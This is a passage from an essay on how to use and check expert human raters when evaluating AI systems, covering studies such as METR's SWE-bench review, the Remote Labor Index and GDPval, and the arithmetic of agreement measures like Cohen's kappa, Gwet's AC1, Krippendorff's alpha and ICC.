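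Machine translation provides an older example. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues at Google re-examined the leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. The competition had relied heavily on crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, who gave each translation an overall score. The researchers instead had professional translators read whole documents and mark every error by type and severity. Each major error usually took 5 points off the score, and each minor error took off 1.

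The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automated scores matched the professionals better than the crowd workers did. But the professionals also used a more demanding method than the competition's original raters, so their expertise may not explain the whole difference.

Later practice suggests that the method mattered a good deal. In 2024, WMT's main task adopted Error Span Annotation, in which raters highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues, who designed it, found that it matched the quality of the full error-marking method at lower cost and without specialists trained in that method. Before paying for experts, an evaluator can therefore test whether ordinary bilingual raters do well enough when they have to mark each error.

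### Whether experts know the standards of practice

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether software needs expert judges, given that a program can test whether code works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an AI agent solves one if its code passes the project's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI and decide whether they would accept each one into the project. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each change.

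METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their automated test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

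Some rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem. This fits the premise that the maintainers knew things about their projects that the tests didn't cover.

The comparison put the AI agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. It also favored the agents, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real reviewer would normally want. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may not apply to current systems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained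 on its problems or solutions.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the tests attached to a code change are often written to confirm that change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. When METR had maintainers look at a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, they found valid work on only 1 of 27 problems. So in these three projects, the tests were mostly too lenient.

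The 68% figure is also a reason for caution about the experts, because these maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. But they judged those changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptance on average, so most of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. An evaluator could reasonably trust such reviewers to separate sound code from broken code, but a single reviewer's yes or no on a nearly finished change is much less reliable.

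A standard of practice also depends on the workplace. Maintainers care about tidy code because they will look after it for years, whereas somebody who needs a script for one afternoon may not. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and judged them by the standard Epoch sets for its employees. None met it, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, though another employer might have accepted the same work.

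### Whether agreement shows a shared standard

Experts may agree because they share a standard, because the cases are easy, or because nearly every case gets the same verdict. The Remote Labor Index shows how hard it can be to tell why they agree.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated adverts and data visualisations. Each comes with a brief and the work a paid professional produced. Three evaluators, drawn from trained workers and subject experts, separately compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's *automation rate* is the share of projects on which most evaluators accept its work. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards,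 especially in design.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. At that point, however, even the best agent had an automation rate of only 2.5%. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on

0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951,

or 95.1% of them. Individual evaluators may have accepted slightly more than the majority did, which would lower the chance figure a little. Even so, 94.4% is weak evidence of a shared standard, because almost any two people who rejected nearly everything would reach it. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

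A second exercise gives better evidence. Evaluators compared two agents' attempts at the same project and chose the first, the second or a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. One evaluator chose the first agent and the other chose the second in only 5.9% of comparisons, against 22% expected by chance. So the evaluators shared a sense of which work was better. The automation rate depends on whether they also shared a sense of what was good enough, which is harder to tell.

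The index's organisers still use human evaluators, partly because an automated judge failed. The Center for AI Safety tuned the judge on older models until its scores matched the human scores of about 3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people had scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overstated how much work they could do.

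It therefore matters who graded the most recent scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The page doesn't identify the judges and leaves its methods to a separate technical document, so it doesn't establish that the three-person procedure was used. One reassuring sign is that the page lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, not far above the 15.8% that human evaluators had given its predecessor, Fable 5. An automated judge that doubled or tripled scores would probably have produced a larger jump.

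Measuring agreement again would also be more useful now that scores are higher. Two evaluators who each accepted 41.3% of projects at random would agree only 51.5% of the time, so agreement near 94% on Fable 5.2's work would be strong evidence of a shared standard. The same level of agreement was not strong evidence in 2025 because scores were lower.

### When experts agree and are wrong

Even clear agreement beyond chance doesn't make a verdict true. Experts often learn from the same textbooks and teachers, so they can share mistakes.

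In the 1980s, many cardiologists believed that drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives, because patients with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief in 1,498 patients. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died during an average of ten months of follow-up, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. If a chatbot had advised against these drugs in 1988, a panel of cardiologists might well have agreed that its advice was poor.

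Shared mistakes are hard to detect because they make experts agree more often. Suppose three experts each give the right verdict on 80% of replies. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of replies and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They are therefore unanimous on 52% of replies, and right on 51.2/52 = 98.5% of those. Now suppose the experts learned the same rules and always make the same mistakes. They are unanimous on every reply but right on only 80%, so this second panel looks more reliable than the first even though its unanimous verdicts are wrong much more often.

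Experts may also agree on something that none of them can judge well. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier research) in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. If three clinicians were each right 55% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their unanimous verdicts would be right only about 65% of the time.

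This evidence matters more for some ratings of chatbot replies than for others. A psychiatrist can recognise that a reply describing a method of suicide is dangerous without being able to predict which reader would act on it. But to rate how much a reply would reduce the user's risk, the psychiatrist would have to make the kind of prediction that clinicians make poorly. The evaluator should ask experts about features they can see in the reply, such as whether it gives a crisis line or encourages the user to contact someone, and use outcome studies to find out which of those features help.

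The problem may grow as AI systems improve. Someone who can't follow an argument may judge it by surface features such as length, as the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* did. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge whether a client would accept an AI's work on a project that had typically taken a human professional 11.5 hours. That may be long enough to spot a corrupt file or a missing room, but all three evaluators could miss a subtle engineering fault, and their unanimous verdict would hide it.

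### Ways to check the experts

Defenders of expert agreement may reply that evaluators can check it by planting known errors, comparing some verdicts with outcomes and bringing in people from outside the profession. Each method catches only some of the experts' shared mistakes.

An evaluator can plant errors, such as a tenfold overdose, in some outputs and count how many the experts catch. This directly tests whether the experts are reading carefully and know the relevant facts. But a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If experts catch all 20 planted errors, they could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. A bigger limitation is that the evaluator can plant only errors that somebody already recognises. In 1988, for example, nobody would have planted a recommendation of flecainide as an error.

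Comparing expert judgments with outcomes can reveal mistakes that nobody recognised, and the evaluator needs outcomes for only a sample of cases. For example, panels of scientists score grant proposals for the US National Institutes of Health, and researchers can later count the resulting publications. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, found that among more than 130,000 funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. But when Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, they found that the scores were poor at separating more productive grants from less productive ones. Someone evaluating AI might likewise be able to trust a panel to reject weak business plans but not to choose between two strong ones.

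These studies could follow only the funded proposals, so they couldn't show whether the panels had rejected better ones. AI evaluations have the same problem when people act only on advice that experts approved. Outcomes can also mislead when experts act on their own predictions. If a clinician correctly judges that a patient is at high risk and arranges care that prevents a suicide, the judgement will look like a false alarm in the records.

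An outside panel can expose assumptions shared within a profession. Nurses and former patients might review replies that psychiatrists have approved, and security engineers might review code that a project's maintainers have accepted. If the outsiders object, the evaluator can ask why and look for a fact that would settle the matter, though sometimes there won't be one. Experts in the same profession can also disagree. Jafari and colleagues recruited three psychiatrists, who disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. If the outsiders don't object, the evaluator has somewhat better evidence that the verdict is sound, but people from different professions can still share a mistake that is common in society.

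## Choosing experts and designing the rating task

The choice of experts and the design of their rating task affect how often the experts agree and how much weight their agreement deserves. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one thorough attempt at both. It covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. For 220 of its tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared an AI model's work with a human professional's and said which was better. The human versions had taken an average of 6.7 hours each.

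### Who counts as an expert

GDPval required its experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation and a record of promotion, recognition and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The experts averaged 14 years of experience. They wrote the tasks, and additional people from each occupation graded the work.

Experience in the same job is evidence that a person knows what colleagues and clients accept. It doesn't show that the person can follow grading instructions, so a quiz is useful even for someone with 14 years of experience. Strict selection rules can also narrow the range of views. The experts' former employers included Goldman Sachs, Apple and the US Department of Defense, and what these experts consider a good report may not suit a firm of five people.

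The word "expert" can cover very different people. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested RubricsTree, a system for grading health chatbots, against a panel of one experienced physician and five "health experts". An evaluator should report each rater's profession as well as the number of raters, because close agreement with that panel is not the same as close agreement with six physicians.

### How many experts, and how many items

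One expert is sometimes enough. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. This avoids long arguments over labels, and it makes sense when a company sets a standard for its own product. A public benchmark that claims to report what professionals think needs more than one expert, because one person's ratings can't show whether others in the profession would agree.

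Using more people also reduces the influence of each person's habits. Suppose an evaluator wants a chatbot's average score, and each rater scores the same number of replies. The uncertainty in the average is then roughly

variance of the average = V(items)/N + V(raters)/R + V(noise)/(N × K)

where N is the number of replies, R the number of different raters and K the number of ratings per reply. V(items) is how much the replies differ in quality, V(raters) how much the raters differ in harshness, and V(noise) the remaining random variation.

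For example, these might be 1, 0.25 and 0.5, with a budget of 600 ratings, three for each of 200 replies. If the same three doctors rate everything, the variance is 0.005 + 0.083 + 0.001 = 0.089, which gives a standard error of 0.30 points. If 30 doctors rate 20 replies each, the middle term falls to 0.008 and the standard error to 0.12. The number of ratings is the same, but the evaluator has to train 30 doctors instead of three. The gain is smaller when the same doctors compare two chatbots, because a harsh doctor marks both down.

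*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in existing ratings. When its analysis accounted for each rater's habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. Few evaluators could pay 20 doctors to read each reply, but the result suggests that ignoring raters' habits makes small panels look more reliable than they are.

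Studies have reached different conclusions about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between two models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings on each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which tried to predict a whole panel's labels from a few of them, got better results in all 15 of its budget settings by spreading ratings across items, and the improvement was significant in 14.

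These studies had different goals, so neither settles the question for expert evaluation. Adding ratings of the same reply reduces only the noise term in the formula above, while adding replies also reduces the items term. An evaluator who mainly wants an average score should therefore usually collect more replies rather than more ratings of each one. But measuring agreement requires at least two ratings on some of the replies.

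Giving experts partly overlapping sets of answers to rate is a sensible compromise. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health chatbot, three experts rated 59 answers between them, and only some of the answers were rated by more than one expert. Ratings of those answers showed that the experts agreed poorly about the quality of communication, which the study could not have detected with a single rating per answer.

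A pilot can show how much a second rater adds. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 diagnostic answers, and a third rescored only the 18 on which they differed most. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, was 0.972 for one rater and 0.986 for the average of two, so the second rater made the scores only slightly more reliable. If one rater's ICC had been 0.40, averaging two would have raised it to 0.57, which would probably have justified the expense of a second rater.

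### Blind and independent ratings

GDPval's graders saw unlabelled work, and the team removed model names from the filenames. The team didn't alter style or content, which could still reveal which model had produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader with a low opinion of one company could have recognised its work and marked it down.

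Rewriting everything in a single style would hide the clues but also remove part of what the graders were judging, since Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout. An easier check is to ask graders, after they have scored a piece, to guess who or what produced it. If they do no better than chance, the clues probably did little harm. If they often guess correctly, the evaluator can check whether their scores differ between correct and incorrect guesses.

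Blinding is sometimes impossible. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, two reviewers could see whether an answer was in English or Chinese. The paper argues that the number of answers, 6,600, made individual models hard to recognise. That is possible, but reading thousands of answers also gives a reviewer practice at spotting the patterns that identify a model.

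Those two reviewers scored separately and then settled their differences in discussion. This is the right order because only scores recorded before the discussion show how far experts agree independently. The evaluator should also hide any automated score until the experts have finished, since seeing it can bias their ratings towards it.

### Context and training

Experts should see at least what the AI system saw, or they can't tell whether it ignored something. GDPval's graders received the full request and its reference files. Their first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the time a professional needed to do the task. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators spent less than 2% of the time the original work took. Reviewing the full context takes time, but without it experts can disagree because each imagines a different situation.

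Training helps raters apply instructions consistently. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that raters interpreted the same criteria differently and struggled to tell neighbouring scores apart. It recommends narrower criteria, a definition and sample response for each score, and practice before the real ratings begin. In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication*, two dental specialists practised on 20 answers that weren't in the final set, then rated 160 and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. No untrained pair rated the same answers, so the study doesn't show how much of that agreement came from the practice.

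Training also changes what agreement means. If a trainer tells doctors to fail every reply without an emergency number and they then agree, this shows that they can follow the rule, but not that doctors in general hold it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a profession shares a standard should also collect some ratings before training.

### What GDPval's grading costs

GDPval collected three pieces of work from each model on each of the 220 tasks, and three people graded each piece. That makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. Each took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

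Using median US wages, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a 109-minute first review costs $86, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, the 1,980 hours needed to grade one model would cost about $94,000. They note that people this experienced probably charge more than the median. At $100 an hour, grading would cost $198,000 per model, and the study graded seven models.

Ranking several pieces of work together saves time because the grader reads the background material only once. Suppose a grader spends half of each one-hour comparison on the request, the reference files and the human's work, and the other half on the model's work. Comparing seven models with the human one at a time takes seven hours per task. Ranking all eight pieces together takes half an hour plus seven half-hours, or four hours. Across the whole exercise, this would cut grading time from 13,860 hours to 7,920 and save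 about $280,000 at $47 an hour. GDPval let graders rank more than two pieces together, so it may have cost less than the simple multiplication suggests.

A ranking of eight pieces contains 28 pairwise comparisons, including comparisons between models. But all 28 come from one grader's ordering, so if the grader misreads one piece, seven of the comparisons may be wrong. The grader may also be tired by the eighth long report.

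Partial overlap would reduce the grading even further. One person could grade all 660 pieces from a model and a second could regrade 100 of them. This would take 760 comparisons instead of 1,980, and researchers could still measure agreement on the pieces graded twice.

### Pairs, scales and checklists

Asking experts to choose the better of two pieces of work suits tasks where quality is easier to recognise than to define. Graders don't have to agree on what 7 out of 10 means, and there is no top score for models to reach. However, the result doesn't show whether the losing piece was usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, and better than the human's in 23%.

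GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them. The measure counts a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement, so two people picking win, tie or loss at random with equal probability would score 56%. The graders clearly shared some sense of quality but disagreed a good deal.

A scale can show that both pieces are good or that both are bad, but each rater has to decide what the numbers mean. A checklist of narrow yes-or-no criteria removes most of that decision, so raters have less to disagree about. The two doctors who gave 4 and 2 to the reply about lifting weights in pregnancy may both have noticed that it didn't mention weights falling on the woman's abdomen, and differed only over how serious the omission was. If the question is "Does the reply warn about falling weights?", both will answer no. Whoever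 wrote the checklist has already decided that the warning matters and how many points it is worth.

With such criteria, agreement can be almost complete. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on professional tasks that involve documents such as blueprints, medical scans and maps. Three experts, who didn't know which model had done the work, independently checked one piece of work for each of 50 tasks and agreed on 99.8% of pass-or-fail verdicts. Chance would have produced only 57.6% agreement, so the result isn't explained by nearly everything failing, as happened in the Remote Labor Index.

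Singh and colleagues attribute the result to objective criteria, which state the expected value or format and how much error to allow. The test also used only the criteria with higher weights. Most of the expertise went into writing the checklists. An expert spent three to eight hours on each of the benchmark's 200 tasks, gathering files, solving the task and writing the criteria, or 600 to 1,600 hours in total. That is less than the roughly 2,000 hours it takes to grade a single model on GDPval, and graders can reuse the checklists for every later model.

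RubricsTree, an automated grader, has over 100 yes-or-no criteria and selects the ones relevant to each health question. Its scores had an ICC of 0.876 with those of the six-person panel, compared with 0.291 for an older grader that gave broad overall scores. On individual verdicts, kappa was 0.787 for RubricsTree and 0.431 for the older grader.

The yes-or-no format probably accounts for part of that difference, but these were two separate graders, and a physician-led panel had also refined RubricsTree's criteria using about 4,000 real questions. That panel and the one that tested the system were only "mostly" separate, so someone may have helped test criteria they had helped refine. RubricsTree's agreement with the experts also varied by subject, with a kappa of 1.000 for questions about a user's health data but 0.657 for medical explanations, where a good answer is harder to reduce to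 facts.

### What a checklist leaves out

An evaluator can raise agreement by dropping criteria that are hard to specify. Two investors will agree on whether a business plan contains a five-year cash-flow table, but perhaps not on whether the plan would persuade anyone. If the checklist includes only the table, they will agree closely, but the score won't measure persuasiveness, which they care about most.

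Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *RubricBench* how this can happen even with careful work. To build a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of AI responses, two people independently wrote a checklist for each request. A senior reviewer then kept the criteria they agreed on and removed any that were subjective, ambiguous or unnecessary. The team acknowledges that yes-or-no criteria favour what people can verify over nuance, and may suit creative writing poorly.

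The study also tested how much a poor checklist matters. Two experienced annotators judged which response was better in 100 of the pairs. They chose correctly 92% of the time with checklists written by people, but only 61% of the time with checklists written by Gemini, when guessing would have given 50%. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54% with the same switch in checklists.

For example, one user in the benchmark asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human checklist requires the response to ask for the rate. The model's checklist tests the arithmetic, so a response that invents a rate of 3% passes and one that asks the user fails. Raters using the model's checklist could therefore agree perfectly and all choose the worse response.

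The benchmark is designed to favour difficult pairs in which the worse response looks more impressive, so checklists may do less damage on ordinary pairs. The accuracy figures also don't show how often the two annotators agreed with each other. Still, a 31-point fall in accuracy among people judging the same responses is strong evidence that a checklist can mislead a competent rater.

The objection therefore shows that agreement doesn't prove a checklist is good, but it isn't a reason to give up checklists. An evaluator can ask experts for an overall verdict on some outputs before showing them the criteria. If the experts prefer a response that scores badly on the checklist, the checklist is probably missing something. They may not be able to say immediately what is missing, but the evaluator will know which responses to ask them about.

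### Does the range of the scale matter?

Qualities such as persuasiveness may still need a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The items ranged from toxic posts to summaries of news articles. The table compares the average human and model scores and shows how reliable the human scores were.

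| Scale | Human average with model average (ICC) | Reliability of 12 people's average (ICC) | Implied reliability of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.65 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.57 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.63 |

The last column applies the standard formula for averaging ratings to the column before it. It shows that much of the human panel's high reliability came from having 12 people, and few expert evaluations can recruit that many.

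The 0–5 scale did best overall, but the differences are small and have no obvious explanation. The 0–100 scale did better than 0–10, the opposite of what we would expect if finer scales confused people. The best scale was 0–100 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing and 0–10 for rating answers to general requests, though each of these results rests on only 25 items. The raters were also students, not specialists in what they were rating.

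A scale of 0–5 is a reasonable default, but a clear definition of each score probably matters more. Keeping the same scale throughout a project also makes sense, because a change of scale can look like a change in quality. When the language models rated the same answers to general requests on all three scales, their scores had an average ICC of only 0.740 after conversion to a common range.

### Faults that show up in the ratings

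Some raters give nearly everything the same score, which inflates agreement, as near-universal rejection did in the Remote Labor Index. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters scored 110 chatbot answers to questions about surgery and blood vessels. On two clinical measures, their scores were identical 98.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.491, with an interval from about 0 to 1, because the scores were bunched together. An anaesthesiologist later matched the agreed scores on 24 of 25 answers, but this result has the same weakness.

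Counting how often each rater used each score will show whether anyone is giving nearly every answer the same score. If one rater gives 4 to everything while the others use the whole range, that rater is probably not distinguishing better answers from worse ones. If everyone gives 4, the answers may be similar in quality. Adding a few answers with obvious faults will show whether the raters can use the rest of the scale.

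Raters may also score items they haven't read. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word reply takes two minutes to read, so a score entered after 15 seconds is suspect. GDPval's software recorded how long graders took, and the graders had to justify their choices in detail. A justification that would fit any reply ("clear and well organised") is another warning sign. A long time is weaker evidence that a rater did read the reply, since the rater may have left the file open while doing something else.

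The order in which raters see replies can also affect their scores. An average reply may look good after a terrible one, and tired raters may become harsher or less careful. In *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication*, two experts rated 400 answers in random order with scheduled breaks. Li and colleagues shuffled the items and left about a week between sessions so raters would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

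In paired comparisons, the evaluator can reverse the order for half the raters. If system A wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average of 55% is a fair estimate of its win rate, and the 10-point gap measures the effect of order. If A had always come first, its lead over an even split would have seemed twice as large as it was.

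## Calculating how far experts agree

Several formulas can turn two experts' ratings of the same outputs into a single measure of agreement. They can give very different results for the same ratings, so a reported agreement of 0.8 means little unless the evaluator says which formula produced it.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two doctors each pass or fail 100 replies from a finished chatbot and 100 from an early prototype.

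| Finished chatbot | Doctor B: pass | Doctor B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: pass | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Doctor A: fail | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

| Prototype | Doctor B: pass | Doctor B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: pass | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Doctor A: fail | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items that both raters labelled the same way. It is (80 + 5)/100 = 85% for the finished chatbot and (45 + 40)/100 = 85% for the prototype.

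Some of that agreement could be luck. Doctor A passed 88% of the finished chatbot's replies and Doctor B passed 87%, so they would have agreed on most of them even if each had passed that share at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in three steps:

1. Find the observed agreement, 0.85.
2. Find the agreement expected by chance. Multiply the two pass rates, multiply the two fail rates, and add the results: 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812.
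3. Divide the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been: (0.85 − 0.7812)/(1 − 0.7812) = 0.31.

For the prototype, chance agreement is 0.53 × 0.52 + 0.47 × 0.48 = 0.5012, and kappa is 0.3488/0.4988 = 0.70. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than they would by chance.

### Why common labels lower kappa

The doctors disagreed on 15 replies in each set, but kappa is less than half as high for the finished chatbot because kappa measures agreement relative to chance. Two doctors who passed replies at random at these rates would disagree on about 22 of the finished chatbot's replies and about 50 of the prototype's, so 15 disagreements is a much smaller improvement over chance for the finished chatbot.

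Statisticians dispute whether this is a fault in kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They both say yes for 118 people, disagree about 7 and never both say no. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet calls this a paradox, because we would expect such raters to count as reliable. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes a reply from Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the people being rated are very alike.

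The reply is persuasive when the rare label is the important one. Gwet's two raters gave seven noes in total, but never for the same person, so nothing in the data suggests that either could recognise someone without the trait. At least one doctor failed each of 20 replies from the finished chatbot, but both doctors failed only 5 of them. If a fail means dangerous advice, a kappa of 0.31 is a more useful warning than 85% agreement.

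Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1. It assumes that raters guess on only some items, whereas kappa calculates chance agreement as if they guessed on all of them. Raters who tossed a coin every time would pass half the replies, so Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread. If *p* is the average pass rate, the estimated share of items involving a guess is 4*p*(1 − *p*). Half of those produce agreement by luck, so chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For the finished chatbot, *p* is 0.875 and chance agreement is 0.219, which gives

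AC1 = (0.85 − 0.219)/(1 − 0.219) = 0.81.

For the prototype, AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is also the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. For a given percentage agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one label becomes more common, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In their example, two raters each say yes 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. The same problem affects the ratings of the finished chatbot. Two doctors who passed 88% and 87% of its replies at random would get an AC1 of about 0.72, not far below the real doctors' 0.81.

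AC1 can also be high when the ratings give little evidence of reliability. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives every item the same label. For example, if Doctor A passes every reply and Doctor B passes 95%, observed and expected agreement are both 95%. These ratings don't show whether Doctor A would recognise a bad reply, whichever formula is used. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks AI harms through social media comments, reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator used only the most common label, but it treats high AC1 values as a sign of strong reliability.

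The choice of coefficient can change the conclusion, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. Menzner and Leidner (2026) recommend this in *Multi-Label Agreement*, along with reporting the raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

### Giving rare labels equal weight

*Macro-F1* measures agreement on each label separately and then averages the results. The F1 for a label is twice the number of items to which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times they used it. For the finished chatbot:

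- F1 for "pass" = 2 × 80/(88 + 87) = 0.91
- F1 for "fail" = 2 × 5/(12 + 13) = 0.40
- macro-F1 = (0.91 + 0.40)/2 = 0.66

The prototype's macro-F1 is 0.85. Evaluators mostly use macro-F1 to compare an automated grader with experts, but it works equally well for comparing two people, and the score is the same whichever person is treated as the reference. Macro-F1 isn't corrected for chance. With two labels, raters who choose at random and use each label half the time would score about 0.50, so a score of 0.66 is only about 0.16 above chance.

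The table shows how much the choice of measure matters for the two sets of replies. It includes Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two raters.

| Measure | Finished chatbot | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

### More raters, missing ratings and numerical scores

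Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. For pass-or-fail labels, a difference counts as 1 and a match as 0. The doctors disagreed on 15% of the finished chatbot's replies. Their pooled ratings contain 175 passes and 25 fails, and 22% of all pairs of these ratings differ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.22 = 0.32.

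Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some don't rate every item. That makes it suitable for studies such as *MATRI*, where only some answers had more than one rating. For numerical scores, alpha uses the squared difference between ratings, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is another measure for numerical scores. It uses the same three sources of variation as the formula for planning a panel: differences between items, differences in raters' harshness, and noise.

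ICC for one rater = V(items)/(V(items) + V(raters) + V(noise))

ICC for the average of k raters = V(items)/(V(items) + (V(raters) + V(noise))/k)

For example, Doctor A gives four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Doctor B gives the same replies 1, 2, 3 and 4. The replies' average scores are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, with a variance of 1.67. The doctors' averages are 3.5 and 2.5, with a variance of 0.5. Doctor B is exactly one point lower every time, so there is no noise. The ICC is 1.67/(1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77 for one doctor and 1.67/(1.67 + 0.25) = 0.87 for the average of both. Alpha is 0.71, though the doctors never gave the same score. Real ratings also contain noise, which inflates the variances of both sets of averages, so statistical software estimates the noise and subtracts its share before calculating the ICC.

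Some studies report a version of the ICC that leaves out V(raters). Here it would be 1.00, because the doctors put the replies in the same order. That version is suitable for ranking replies, but not for applying a pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, Doctor A would pass two replies and Doctor B only one.

| Ratings | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Unordered labels from two raters who both rated everything | Cohen's kappa |
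| Labels or scores from several raters, with some missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores that the evaluator will use singly | ICC for one rater |
| Scores that the evaluator will average | ICC for an average |
| Labels where the rare one matters as much as the common one | Macro-F1 |

Percentage agreement is worth reporting alongside any of them, since it is the easiest to understand.

### High agreement with a low alpha

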